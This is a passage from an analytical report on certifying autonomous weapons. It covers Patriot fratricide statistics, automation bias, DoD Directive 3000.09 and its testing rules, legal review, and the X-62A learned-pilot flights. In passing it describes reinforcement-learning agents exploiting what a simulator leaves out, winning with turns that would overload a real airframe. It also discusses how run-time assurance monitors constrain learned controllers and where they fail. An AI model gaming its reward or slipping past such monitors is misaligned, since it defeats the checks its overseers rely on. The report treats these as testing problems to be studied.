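The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of enemy missiles during the 30 days of the campaign, a ratio it gave as 4,000 to 1. The coalition had also deployed about 60 Patriot units. If every unit had observed every flight once, there would have been 2.46 million observations, but many flights never came within range of a given unit, and a unit might observe others repeatedly. The board said only that the possible observations were "in the millions".

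Suppose that Patriot and its crews wrongly shot down a friendly aircraft once in every million observations. This rate is an illustration, not a finding of the board. Over two million observations, the expected number of shootdowns would be:

2,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 2

If the errors were independent, the chance of having none during the campaign would be about 14%. A system that observes enough friendly aircraft can therefore be likely to kill friendly pilots even if it is right 99.9999% of the time.

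The same two shootdowns also give very different error rates, depending on what they are divided by.

| Divided by | Wrongful shootdowns | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly observations (assumed to be two million) | 2 | 1 in a million |
| Coalition flights | 2 | 1 in 20,500 |
| Engagements by US Patriot units | 2 of 11 | 18% |

The 18% figure depends heavily on how many missiles Iraq fired. If Patriot had engaged 900 missiles instead of nine, with the same air traffic and the same two errors, the figure would have been about 0.2%, even though the system would have been no better at recognising friendly aircraft.

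The zero-failure test requires about three million independent observations without an error to show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below one in a million. No exercise could plausibly provide that many. But the errors were not spread evenly over all flights. The Tornado was descending towards a battery, its transponder was silent, and its flight profile met the programmed criteria. Testers would have had a good chance of finding the problem by flying a few dozen such approaches with the transponder switched off, though those flights would not have given a good estimate of how often it would occur in war.

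### What earlier tests had found

Before the war, Brigadier General Howard Bromberg told Riggs's news team that he was comfortable with the newest Patriot missile, and cited "numerous test shots". Such shots can show that an interceptor hits a ballistic missile, but they provide little evidence of how often the system would misclassify an aircraft in a month of heavy traffic. Training also emphasized ballistic missiles. An Army briefing quoted by Government Executive said that Patriot officers had focused mainly on them for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied".

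Other tests did reveal the problem. Hawley (2007) reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that a series of operational tests had shown that the computer could misclassify tracks. Software upgrades did not fully fix this, and the findings never reached operator training. According to the Army briefing, too few aircraft had been positively identified in tests and exercises in the region. The Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that Mode 4's poor performance in many exercises had never led to a proper fix.

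Units also saw false tracks shortly before the invasion. A battery in Jordan had seen nonexistent missiles on its screens, but units in Kuwait were not warned, according to an Army report that Riggs cites. In Kuwait, his team watched a contractor from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst into a command post shouting at soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers said they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce the false tracks, so crews could not practise recognising them.

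The Army already had reason to doubt Patriot's aircraft classifications, but it sent crews to war who had learned to trust them. More testing would therefore have helped only if someone had acted on the results.

### Over-reliance on the computer

Psychologists call unwarranted reliance on automated advice "automation bias". The Patriot operator's job contributed to it. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's study, described the job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. After hours of watching a system that seems to work, an operator has to notice that something is wrong, work out what is really there and overrule the computer, all within that minute. The Patriot unit that fired on White launched its missiles before anyone checked whether the track was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, which, according to Riggs, the operators could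 have done by pressing a control.

To see how much depends on the crew, suppose the computer misclassifies 20 friendly aircraft as missiles in two million observations and would fire at all of them if nobody intervened.

| Share of errors the crew catches | Friendly aircraft shot down |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.2 on average |
| 90% | 2 |
| 50% | 10 |
| None | 20 |

A crew that always accepts the computer's classification adds no protection. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated. This matters for current US policy, which exempts some defensive systems from senior approval if people supervise them.

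Testers can measure the crew's contribution by giving them false tracks without warning and counting how many they reject. They also need to mix in real threats and count how many of those the crew wrongly rejects.

### Changes after the shootdowns

After White's death, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that there is often too little time to get permission before a ballistic missile lands, so the rule protected pilots but potentially put troops on the ground in serious danger. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles at them. Because Patriot fired no more missiles during the war, the lack of further shootdowns is not evidence that anyone had fixed the classification errors.

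The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly before Patriot fires. With it, operators can prevent automatic launches without putting launchers on standby. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), which Hawley also wrote, calls it a step back from fully automated engagement. Instructors added incidents like those of 2003 to crew training and taught operators how to check a classification. The RAF board's reviewing officer recommended an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of transponder failure.

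Training improved less than the equipment. The Army Research Laboratory found that soldiers preparing for a test of new Patriot software in 2005 and 2006 completed the training events but did not meet their performance objectives. A later test led the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to warn that Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. In 2017, Hawley wrote that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script.

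### Which unit to certify

Strong evidence indicates that the machine itself was unreliable. Several batteries displayed missiles that were not there, and better training would not have prevented those errors. Riggs's sources said that on the day after White's death, the battery that had fired at him displayed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The sources believed that these were friendly aircraft.

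The battery did not fire at any of them, because its officers no longer trusted the system. On the night White died, another battery about 100 miles farther south also held its fire. Its screen showed the other F/A-18 in White's flight as a missile, and the battery had orders to launch, but its officers checked the flight data first. That battery had more time, so its decision does not show that its crew was more skilled. If these accounts are right, knowing the computer's error rate would not have been enough to predict how many aircraft Patriot would shoot down.

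The Tornado inquiry supports the same conclusion. A Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shot, and a short delay probably would have too. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the incident had no single cause. Hawley judged that the "total system" of hardware and crew was not reliable enough. In 1992 he had warned the Army about over-reliance on automation, so he had some stake in this explanation. But the RAF board and the Defense Science Board also found faults in both the technology and how people used it.

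The Army would not have found the danger in the standby procedure by certifying only the radar, software and missile, because the software fired as designed when a launcher returned to ready in automatic mode. Such certification would be enough if the fault lay only in the machine. Testers could replay millions of recorded tracks, set a limit on false missile classifications, and repeat the test for every software update. This would be relatively cheap and would make the manufacturer responsible for errors it can fix.

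If the fault lay in how the parts worked together, certification has to cover a battery with an ordinary crew, its communications, its IFF codes and its rules for firing. Hawley's 2011 article recommends testing "the manned system in its organizational context". This is much more expensive than testing the equipment alone. Patriot crews change often, and a result from one experienced crew may not apply to its replacements. Testers would have to sample crews as well as tracks, because repeated trials with the same crew are not independent.

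A certificate for the whole battery would also limit where and how the Army could use it. The battery that shot down the Tornado had no Mode 1 codes and only a relayed link to headquarters, so it would probably not have met the conditions of its certificate. Its commanders would then have had to either leave troops without missile defence until the equipment arrived or use the battery under stricter firing rules.

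## Directive 3000.09 and legal review: what must be shown before fielding

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, is the main US policy on building and fielding autonomous weapons. It requires designers to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it requires the armed forces to test each weapon before they field it. It does not ban any type of weapon or require a person to approve each attack.

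According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the military's revised targeting doctrine of April 2026 refers to a possible future need for "completely autonomous systems". Asked about it, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. That may be true today, but a commander who stopped keeping a human in the loop would not necessarily breach Directive 3000.09.

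The 2023 version of the directive may no longer be current. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update it and required a review every year. That deadline fell by the end of September, so anyone preparing a weapon for approval should check which version applies. The department's 2024 test manual and 2025 guidebook both build on the 2023 version.

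### What counts as sufficient confidence

Testing, training and doctrine must together provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as anticipated in realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt to it. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or get further input from the operator. It must also be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failure.

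The limits on time and area are fairly easy to test. Testers can set a boundary and a deadline, cut the radio link, and count how often the weapon overruns either. Adaptation is much harder to test because what the enemy does depends on what the weapon has already done. If a drone recognises tanks mainly by their turrets, the enemy will hide the turrets under sheeting after a few losses. A test team that leaves its targets unchanged learns only how the drone will perform in the first days of a war. To learn more, the team needs people who play the enemy, watch which targets the drone attacks, and change their disguises between rounds. The drone's results in the last round are then more useful than its average, which includes rounds against an enemy who knew nothing about it.

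The directive's glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". Developers do not have to reach the lowest possible risk by building a weapon that never attacks.

The directive leaves it to officials to set numbers for "sufficient" and "acceptable". The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering oversees work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" and on standards for developmental testing and safety certification. The choice of numbers matters a great deal, as the zero-failure formula shows. The table gives the number of encounters with civilians or civilian objects that a weapon would have to go through without attacking any of them.

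| Highest acceptable rate of wrongful attack | Encounters needed at 80% confidence | Encounters needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 161 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,609 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 16,094 | 29,956 |

One programme could run 161 encounters and another 29,956, and both could claim sufficient confidence.

There is good reason to give each weapon its own threshold. A jammer that wrongly disables a civilian drone does far less damage than a munition that wrongly hits a bus, and the directive ties the standard of testing to the potential consequences of an unintended engagement. But if nobody fixes a weapon's threshold before its trials, officials can call any result sufficient. This is the same problem as deciding after the trials how many failures to allow, and it is harder for outsiders to detect now that the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation's findings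 are no longer public.

### The two senior reviews

An autonomous weapon outside the exempt classes needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest military officer, are among the three both times.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
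| Third official | Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment |
| Human judgement | The design makes it possible | Controls, doctrine and training have demonstrated it |
| Risks to non-targets | The design and plan for use account for them | No separate check |
| Testing | Plans are in place | Tests have assessed performance and reliability in realistic conditions |
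| Correcting faults | No separate check | Developers have shown that they can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Monitoring | No separate check | A system is in place to detect changes in conditions, data and use |
| Legal review | Preliminary | Complete |

At the fielding review, reviewers must verify that testers have assessed the weapon's reliability, but no item on the review's list requires a particular result. The explicit check on risks to non-targets, which include civilians, comes before development, when reviewers have a design and little or no test data. At the fielding review, they must consider whether the testing was adequate given the potential consequences of an unintended engagement, so they would almost certainly have to consider civilians. However, the list doesn't require them to ask how often the weapon attacked civilian vehicles in tests.

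The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the two approvals and the checks that go with them in cases of urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the separate rules on testing, so a weapon fielded under it should still have been through trials.

### Which weapons are exempt

Four classes of weapon do not need senior review.

- Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected.
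- Weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if they target only equipment and an operator supervises them.
- Weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, on the same two conditions.
- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

These weapons still need testing and a legal review. The exemption depends on how the armed forces intend to use a weapon, not on its past errors. An air-defence system that protects a base from missiles, as Patriot does, would probably be exempt, even though Patriot units killed three friendly airmen in 2003. The reason for the exemption is presumably that a supervisor can intervene and the targets are machines. But Patriot's crews had very little time to intervene in 2003, and two of the targets were aircraft with people aboard.

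Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous can depend on how the operator selects targets. A munition is semi-autonomous if the operator selects a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, and leaves it to attack the tanks in that group. If the operator selects only a model of tank, and the munition attacks any it finds, the weapon is autonomous. The Department of Defense treats a weapon with both modes as autonomous. Officials have to document any finding that a weapon is exempt, both before development and before fielding. A department-wide working group can advise them, but only if they ask.

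Commanders may not move an exempt weapon into another role without approval. For example, a gun that a ship's crew uses against incoming missiles would need senior review before anyone let it find and attack small boats on its own.

### Testing again after changes

An approved weapon needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected countermeasures change so substantially that they fall outside the original approval. Moving a tank-hunting drone from desert to city would presumably qualify. Retraining its classifier on a few thousand new images is less clear, because the drone's behaviour may change while its code stays the same, and the directive sets no threshold for substantial change. A programme could also make twenty small updates, none of which triggers a review, and end up with a very different weapon.

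The testing rules cover some of these smaller changes. The rules apply to every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, whatever its acquisition path and whether or not it is on the Director's oversight list. Engineers must verify that the hardware and software meet the specification, and validate that they do what users need. Testers must look for unanticipated behaviour that emerges when parts interact. For example, two drones might each treat the other's attack as confirmation of a target, much as Patriot batteries reinforced one another's errors.

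After the initial operational test, the directive requires further changes to be tested to ensure that they have not degraded critical safety features. A new or revised "operating state", such as searching, tracking or attacking, needs its own tests, and a change in how the weapon moves between states may require repeating operational testing on the whole system. This rule is sensible given Hawley's account of the shootdown of Lieutenant White, in which a launcher fired after moving from standby to ready. Testing every possible move between states would have included that one.

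Testers must also confirm that developers can quickly reprogram a weapon's AI using new data. This lets developers correct a dangerous error within days, before it kills more people, but troops may then go into battle with a version that has barely been tested. The directive requires both quick reprogramming and testing, and leaves programmes to balance them.

### How the manual turns this into procedures

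Operational testers follow the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), or Manual 5000.101. Its most useful requirement is for four sets of data. Developers train a model on one set and tune it on another. They share a third with the testers so that both can measure the finished model in the same way. The testers also keep a fourth, independent set that the developers never see, which shares no examples with the others and includes conditions missing from the training data.

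The independent test set has to stay secret because developers who can try many versions of a classifier on it may pick one that scored well by luck. Suppose they build 20 versions, each right 90% of the time, and try them all on the same 100 images. If the versions make their errors independently, the best will score about 95%. The developers can submit that version and report its score in good faith, but it will score about 90% on new images. The effect is usually smaller in practice because real versions tend to share errors, though it grows with every extra version they try.

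The secret test set also loses its value gradually, because each time developers learn why a weapon failed, they learn something about what is in the set. The manual lets testers enlarge the set over time, which helps if the additions come from the conditions troops actually meet.

Testers also have to show that their data are adequate. The manual suggests measuring how much the test data differ from the training data, and whether they contain the combinations of features found in the operational environment. For example, a data set may have many pictures of snow and many of camouflage nets, but none of nets covered in snow.

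Combinatorial testing, one of the methods the manual mentions, deals with this efficiently. Ten conditions with five settings each make millions of combinations but only 1,125 pairings, because there are 45 pairs of conditions and 25 ways to set each pair. Each trial covers 45 pairings at once, so a good plan can cover all of them in a few dozen trials. This works very well for finding faults that two conditions cause together, but it will miss many faults that need three or more, and a few dozen trials cannot show that a failure is rare.

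The manual also requires testers to assess whether users can predict what the weapon will do and whether they can recognise unexpected behaviour and react to it. In live-fire testing, which covers how well a weapon survives attack and how much damage it does, testers must try to deceive the AI and corrupt its data. The manual sets no general pass mark. Programmes must report measures such as accuracy, precision (the share of identified targets that really are targets) and recall (the share of real targets that the system identifies), and developers retrain a model until it reaches the values in the programme's own requirements.

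Those procedures concentrate on supervised learning, in which software learns from labelled examples. They exclude reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, and generative AI, the technology at the centre of the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with the company Anthropic. The department intends to add both when test procedures for them mature. Directive 3000.09 excludes neither, so a weapon that uses reinforcement learning must still meet the directive's standard, although there is no detailed manual for testing it operationally.

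### The guidebook for earlier testing

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives developmental testers non-binding advice. It acknowledges that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often vague, inconsistent or untestable, and that opaque components perform in unknown ways in untested scenarios. Removing the operator also shifts responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, developer and tester.

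The methods it recommends include certifying a system for particular tasks, assurance cases and run-time assurance. An assurance case is a structured argument, tied to evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. In run-time assurance, a separate, simpler system monitors a complex controller and takes over when it nears a set limit. This is attractive because engineers can test a simple monitor much more thoroughly than a learned model. A monitor can stop a drone from leaving its area or attacking after its deadline. It is much less help when a drone inside its area mistakes an ambulance for a troop carrier, because spotting that error requires a system that recognises ambulances.

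The guidebook is optional, so a programme can ignore these methods and still comply with policy. Their use depends largely on whether the programme has experienced people who insist on them.

### Who is left to check

In May 2025, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation and ordered the office to drop any duties that were redundant or not required by statute. Congress requires the Director to approve operational test plans for major programmes, so that work should continue. Some of the Director's other duties under Directive 3000.09, such as setting standards for the data that programmes collect after fielding, may be more likely to be dropped because they come from the department's own policy. In a further memo in November 2025, Hegseth called for less test oversight and simpler test requirements.

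Supporters of these changes can point out that the old system was slow. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) found that the department expected 79 major programmes to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable capability. But in the GAO's view, programmes often start with unrealistic plans and testing reveals the problems, so it did not mainly blame testers for the delays.

The GAO compared test policies with the practices of leading companies, which involve testers early, test in repeated cycles, use detailed digital models of the product and keep asking users for feedback. It found that the policies for major and middle-tier programmes, which account for most spending on weapons, largely lacked these practices. Of its 13 recommendations, the department accepted seven in full and five in part. The Navy rejected the other, which would have required test plans to formalise continuing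 input from users. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies*, the Navy argued that its policy already covered this.

The GAO report is good evidence that testing starts too late. It provides much less evidence on whether the test results are right, since the GAO examined policies and planning documents for eight programmes and did not recheck any trials. The GAO finished its draft before the November memo and did not assess whether reducing oversight would help, so its evidence supports starting tests earlier but not having fewer people check them.

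A second GAO report, published on 14 October 2026, looked at ten AI projects out of more than 300. This was the survey in which three officials did not know whether anyone would monitor their system after fielding. Four officials also said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, according to KJZZ. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system operationally. Finding risks is not necessarily a bad sign, because a team that looks properly will usually find some. The other four teams are harder to judge without knowing how hard they looked. The GAO selected the projects, and some were at an early stage, so the answers do not show how common these problems are across all the projects.

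The department unit responsible for these principles had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks in its plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO's review, told reporters that the principles came in a memo and were not formal rules. For autonomous weapons, however, Directive 3000.09 makes consistency with the responsible AI plan one of the conditions of the senior reviews, so reviewers have to check weapons against an incomplete plan.

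The working council meant to coordinate the effort did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and four parts of the Department of Defense told the GAO that they had struggled with problems the council might have helped to solve. The council still had no charter, although the department's own plan had called for one. The GAO recommended issuing the charter and dealing with the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed to both but had done neither by 22 October, though eight days is too short a time to judge it by. It is more worrying that officials had told the GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts while their office was being reorganised.

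Three Democratic senators, Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, had already written to the Pentagon in September that it seemed to be putting adoption ahead of governance. Responsibility for testing may also move. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes Project Agincourt, the plan to have a command for autonomous warfare operating by October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the task force that trains with and deploys the weapons would also test them operationally. A Senate committee's defence bill would likewise give a new robotics command authority over operational tests. People who have to fight with a weapon have a strong interest in honest results, but a command meant to field drones quickly also has reasons to accept the drones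 it tests.

### Legal review and the data it needs

In a legal review, a state checks whether it can use a weapon lawfully before adopting it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states that have joined the protocol to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon "in some or all circumstances". The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews weapons under its own policies. Directive 3000.09 requires the legal review to cover all applicable domestic and international law, especially the law of war.

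Legal reviewers consider how a state expects to use a weapon, and do not have to foresee every possible misuse. A rifle passes even though a soldier can shoot a civilian with it, because the soldier chooses the target. An autonomous weapon does part of the target selection itself, so reviewers must also assess its errors in recognising targets, and only tests can show how common those errors are.

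An overall accuracy figure is of little use for this. Different rules call for different data.

| Rule | What the lawyer needs from the testers |
|---|---|
| Do not use a weapon that cannot be directed at a specific military target | The rate of attacks on each type of civilian object, by terrain, weather and range |
| Do not attack people who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight | Results from trials that include such people, represented by actors or dummies |
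| Call off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian | How late an operator can abort, and how often the abort works |
| Do not cause excessive civilian harm | The area the warhead affects, and how often the weapon misses people nearby |

For every row, the lawyer also needs to know how many trials produced the result and which software version the testers used.

The words "in some or all circumstances" allow a lawyer to approve a weapon for some uses and not others. For example, a munition that confuses tractors with rocket launchers might be lawful at sea but unlawful in farmland, so the lawyer could approve it only for use at sea. This works only if the testers reported results separately for each environment and the officer who launches the weapon is told of the restriction. Test findings about Patriot's classification errors, for instance, did no good until they reached the crews.

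Reviewers may also have less time. Hegseth signed a memo on 28 September 2026 to speed up the fielding of weapons that shoot down drones, many of which are probably exempt from senior review because they defend bases against machines. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should complete their reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need. Officials must grant interim approval if testing indicates low or manageable risk, and a service may not repeat another's safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November.

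Ten days may be enough for legal review of a simple interceptor with extensive test results, and troops under drone attack are in danger while they wait. The deadline starts when the lawyer has the required information, so a careful lawyer can insist on proper data first. Reusing old results is the more serious risk. A system that passed its safety review at a remote desert base may behave differently beside a civilian airport, and someone has to notice that the use has changed.

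### Why proportionality resists a pass mark

The rule of proportionality in Additional Protocol I requires attackers to weigh expected civilian harm against the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Testers can measure some of the inputs to this judgement by comparing a weapon's estimates of how many people are near a target with the actual number, and a warhead's predicted blast with the real one.

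They cannot measure military advantage in the same way, because it depends on the commander's plan. Suppose a drone attack on a truck is likely to kill two civilians. The attack may well be lawful if the truck carries a missile that its crew is about to fire at a city, but it is almost certainly unlawful if the truck carries blankets for an enemy barracks. The drone's camera may show the same scene in both cases. Training it on more test images labelled "proportionate" or "disproportionate" would not help it distinguish the two cases unless it also had reliable information about the truck's load and the state of the battle.

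There is also no agreed way to weigh civilian lives against military gains. Testers could ask a panel of experienced commanders and lawyers to judge a set of cases, then score the weapon by how often its decisions matched theirs. The score would be informative for cases where the panel was nearly unanimous, but it would mean very little for cases where the panel was closely divided, which are the ones where a commander most needs help.

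Averages can also mislead, because the rule applies to each attack separately. If a weapon carries out 99 attacks that harm no civilians and then kills 40 civilians to destroy one empty lorry, it has killed an average of 0.4 civilians per attack. The last attack would be unlawful even if that average were better than the record of human pilots.

A practical alternative is for the commander to make the judgement in advance and set a limit for the weapon. The order might be to attack rocket launchers in a certain valley for the next 30 minutes, and to hold fire if anyone who might be a civilian is within 100 metres. Testers can set a pass mark for following that order, then put people at 90 metres, at night and behind walls, and count how often the weapon attacks anyway. The commander remains responsible for choosing a lawful limit.

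The weakness of this approach is that the commander's judgement can go out of date. A launcher that was worth attacking at noon may be out of ammunition by half past twelve, or a ceasefire may have begun. The longer a weapon searches by itself, the less likely the judgement is to still hold. Time limits therefore matter for proportionality as well as reliability, and a certificate should state the longest search that the evidence supports.

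### The British approach

Britain has joined Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 binds it. Its Ministry of Defence also has rules on AI, JSP 936, which cover AI throughout the ministry, whereas Directive 3000.09 covers weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions. A program that recommends targets to a human planner, but is not part of a weapon, could therefore fall under the British rules and outside the American directive. The broader British scope is an advantage because a bad recommendation can lead to the same deaths whether an officer or a drone acts on it.

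The British system also relies on named individuals. *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a report by the Ministry of Defence's Responsible AI Senior Officers, describes work to put governance, risk management, training and clear accountability in place. As the title suggests, much of this was still preparation. This accountability gives someone a reason to ask for better evidence, but it does not settle how much evidence is enough. British officers deciding whether a weapon is safe to field therefore face much the same difficulty as American officers interpreting "sufficient confidence".

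### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2019, they endorsed eleven guiding principles, including legal review of new weapons and risk assessment throughout design, testing and deployment. The principles are not binding and contain no standard for testing. On 21 November 2026, states agreed on a new two-year mandate for the talks. Because states decide by consensus, a single government can block an agreement.

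The United States has long preferred voluntary commitments to a new treaty. In 2023 it sponsored a political declaration calling on states to test military AI rigorously, within well-defined uses and throughout its life. States should also monitor systems that keep learning to ensure that critical safety features do not degrade. These commitments closely resemble those in Directive 3000.09. According to the Department of Defense, 58 countries had endorsed the declaration by September 2025, but Russia and China had not. Russia says existing law is sufficient and opposes new binding rules.

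The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, has called since 2021 for a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The treaty would also limit what other autonomous weapons may target, and where and for how long they may be used. Austria and many other states want a broadly similar treaty that would ban some weapons and regulate the rest.

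A ban on unpredictable weapons would make test evidence decisive, but it would require a different kind of evidence from a reliability figure. A weapon that always mistakes ambulances for troop carriers is predictable, though nobody should field it, while one that makes one error in 10,000 encounters, for reasons nobody can find, is much more reliable but harder to predict. Testers could measure predictability by asking trained operators before each trial to forecast what the weapon will do, then counting the wrong forecasts. The American manual already requires testers to assess how well users can predict a system's actions. Negotiators would still have to agree on how many wrong forecasts make a weapon too unpredictable to use.

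## The X-62A: flight tests of a learned pilot

The X-62A is a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force uses as a test aircraft. Software trained by machine learning has been flying it since December 2022. The engineers could not verify everything the software might do, so they relied on run-time assurance, in which a simpler monitor is ready to take over if the aircraft nears a set limit. This can keep an aircraft safe in the air, but a weapon's choice of target is much harder to monitor.

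### From simulator to dogfight

The X-62A dates from the 1990s and can imitate the handling of other aircraft. According to Breaking Defense (2023), an upgrade added a computer system that can host piloting software, known as agents, from different organisations. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, used the aircraft for its Air Combat Evolution programme, which began in 2019. In 2020, the agent that won a DARPA contest beat an F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator.

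Agents first flew the real aircraft on 12 flights between 1 and 16 December 2022. Their opponents were all simulated. DARPA shared the flights with a programme run by the Air Force's research laboratory, AFRL. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that four developers supplied agents for DARPA's part, and that the team saved a year or more by skipping a planned stage with smaller aircraft.

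In September 2023, agents flew the X-62A in dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. They started with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose encounters, in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour, according to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). If that was their closing speed, they were little more than a second from collision. Two pilots aboard the X-62A could disengage the agent but never had to during the dogfights. With so little time to react, the pilots would have been a weak safeguard on their own.

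The team made 21 test flights from December 2022 to September 2023, according to Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that all 21 took place before the dogfights, so the total may be higher. According to The Debrief, Colonel James Valpiani, who ran the Air Force's test pilot school, said the agents had not violated the training rules, which codify pilots' safety and ethical norms.

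If a single version of the software had made 21 independent flights without a violation, its violation rate would be below about 13% per flight, with 95% confidence. But the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights, so the evidence for any one version is much weaker. The flights are better evidence that a team can test learned agents safely, which was their stated purpose. Valpiani acknowledged that there was still no pathway for certifying an aircraft controlled by machine learning, according to Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*.

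### Training, flying and retraining

The agents learned by trial and error in simulation. The training program rewards manoeuvres that produce good results and adjusts the agent's network to make them more likely. In *Autonomy for the World*, Shield AI, one of the developers, describes millions of simulated dogfights a day, with the best agents facing increasingly capable opponents.

An agent trained this way can exploit anything the simulation leaves out. In early simulations, agents consistently beat human pilots, but no rule penalised them for overloading the aircraft's structure. Some of their wins may have depended on turns that would have broken a real F-16. Engineers added structural limits before the live flights.

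Shield AI then tested its agents in detailed simulations and connected them to real aircraft hardware before flying them under supervision. To qualify for flight, an agent was expected to shoot down its opponent in more than 90% of offensive matches and be shot down in fewer than 10% of defensive ones. Crews would stop a fight if the aircraft dropped below 10,000 feet or came within 1,000 feet of another. Johns Hopkins APL, a university laboratory, wrote the software that connected every agent to the aircraft. It coded the training rules and safety protocols into this software and used it to look for problems before flights.

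The first flights showed "some differences" from simulation, according to DARPA. In one example from Shield AI, pilots noticed that the agent closed in too aggressively when lining up a gunshot, and suggested limiting its closing speed based on its distance from the target. Engineers built this limit into the training, and the agent's precision and safety improved at the next test.

These corrections could be quick. Engineers loaded new software while the aircraft waited to take off, and crews switched between versions of an agent in the air. But retraining can change behaviour that pilots have already checked. For a weapon, large enough changes would require repeat reviews under Directive 3000.09.

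Officials withheld the results of the dogfights on national security grounds, so outsiders cannot compare the agents' success against a human pilot with the 90% target in simulation. That comparison would be one of the most useful measures of the gap between simulation and flight.

The flights also left out much of what makes air combat difficult. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a test pilot's paper, noted that the tests lacked real sensors, contested environments and uncooperative opponents. Their absence would have limited what the tests could show about distribution shift.

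Have Remy, a 2025 project, randomly varied its simulations to prepare agents for unfamiliar conditions, in the hope that real flight would fall within the range they had practised. Aerospace America reports that Lockheed Martin built dozens of agents to dodge missiles, and that the best advanced through increasingly realistic simulations. At least five then made about six live flights between them, with simulated missiles. The participants concluded that the agents had coped with the move to a real aircraft, but they were judging their own project, based on roughly one flight per agent.

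When one agent needed to turn left, it banked right and pushed the nose down, so the crew floated out of their seats. The manoeuvre may have been safe, but a pilot flying alongside would find it hard to anticipate.

In April 2026, the X-62A flew with a real infrared sensor. AVweb's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* reports that an agent used the sensor's data to carry out 27 intercepts of a T-38 training jet over eight flights. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) calls the intercepts successful. If there were no failed attempts and all 27 intercepts were independent, they would support a claim of at least 89% reliability at 95% confidence. If intercepts on the same flight were so alike that only the eight flights counted as independent, the figure would fall to 69%. Both figures would apply only to following a target that people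 had already chosen.

### Run-time assurance

Run-time assurance lets engineers verify a filter instead of the much larger learned network. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) describes an arrangement in which the main controller proposes a command and the filter checks it before it reaches the vehicle's controls. The filter passes safe commands through unchanged and replaces unsafe ones.

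*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes two main ways to intervene. A "Simplex" system switches to a backup controller, while an "active set invariance filter" gradually adjusts the original command to keep it within the safety limits.

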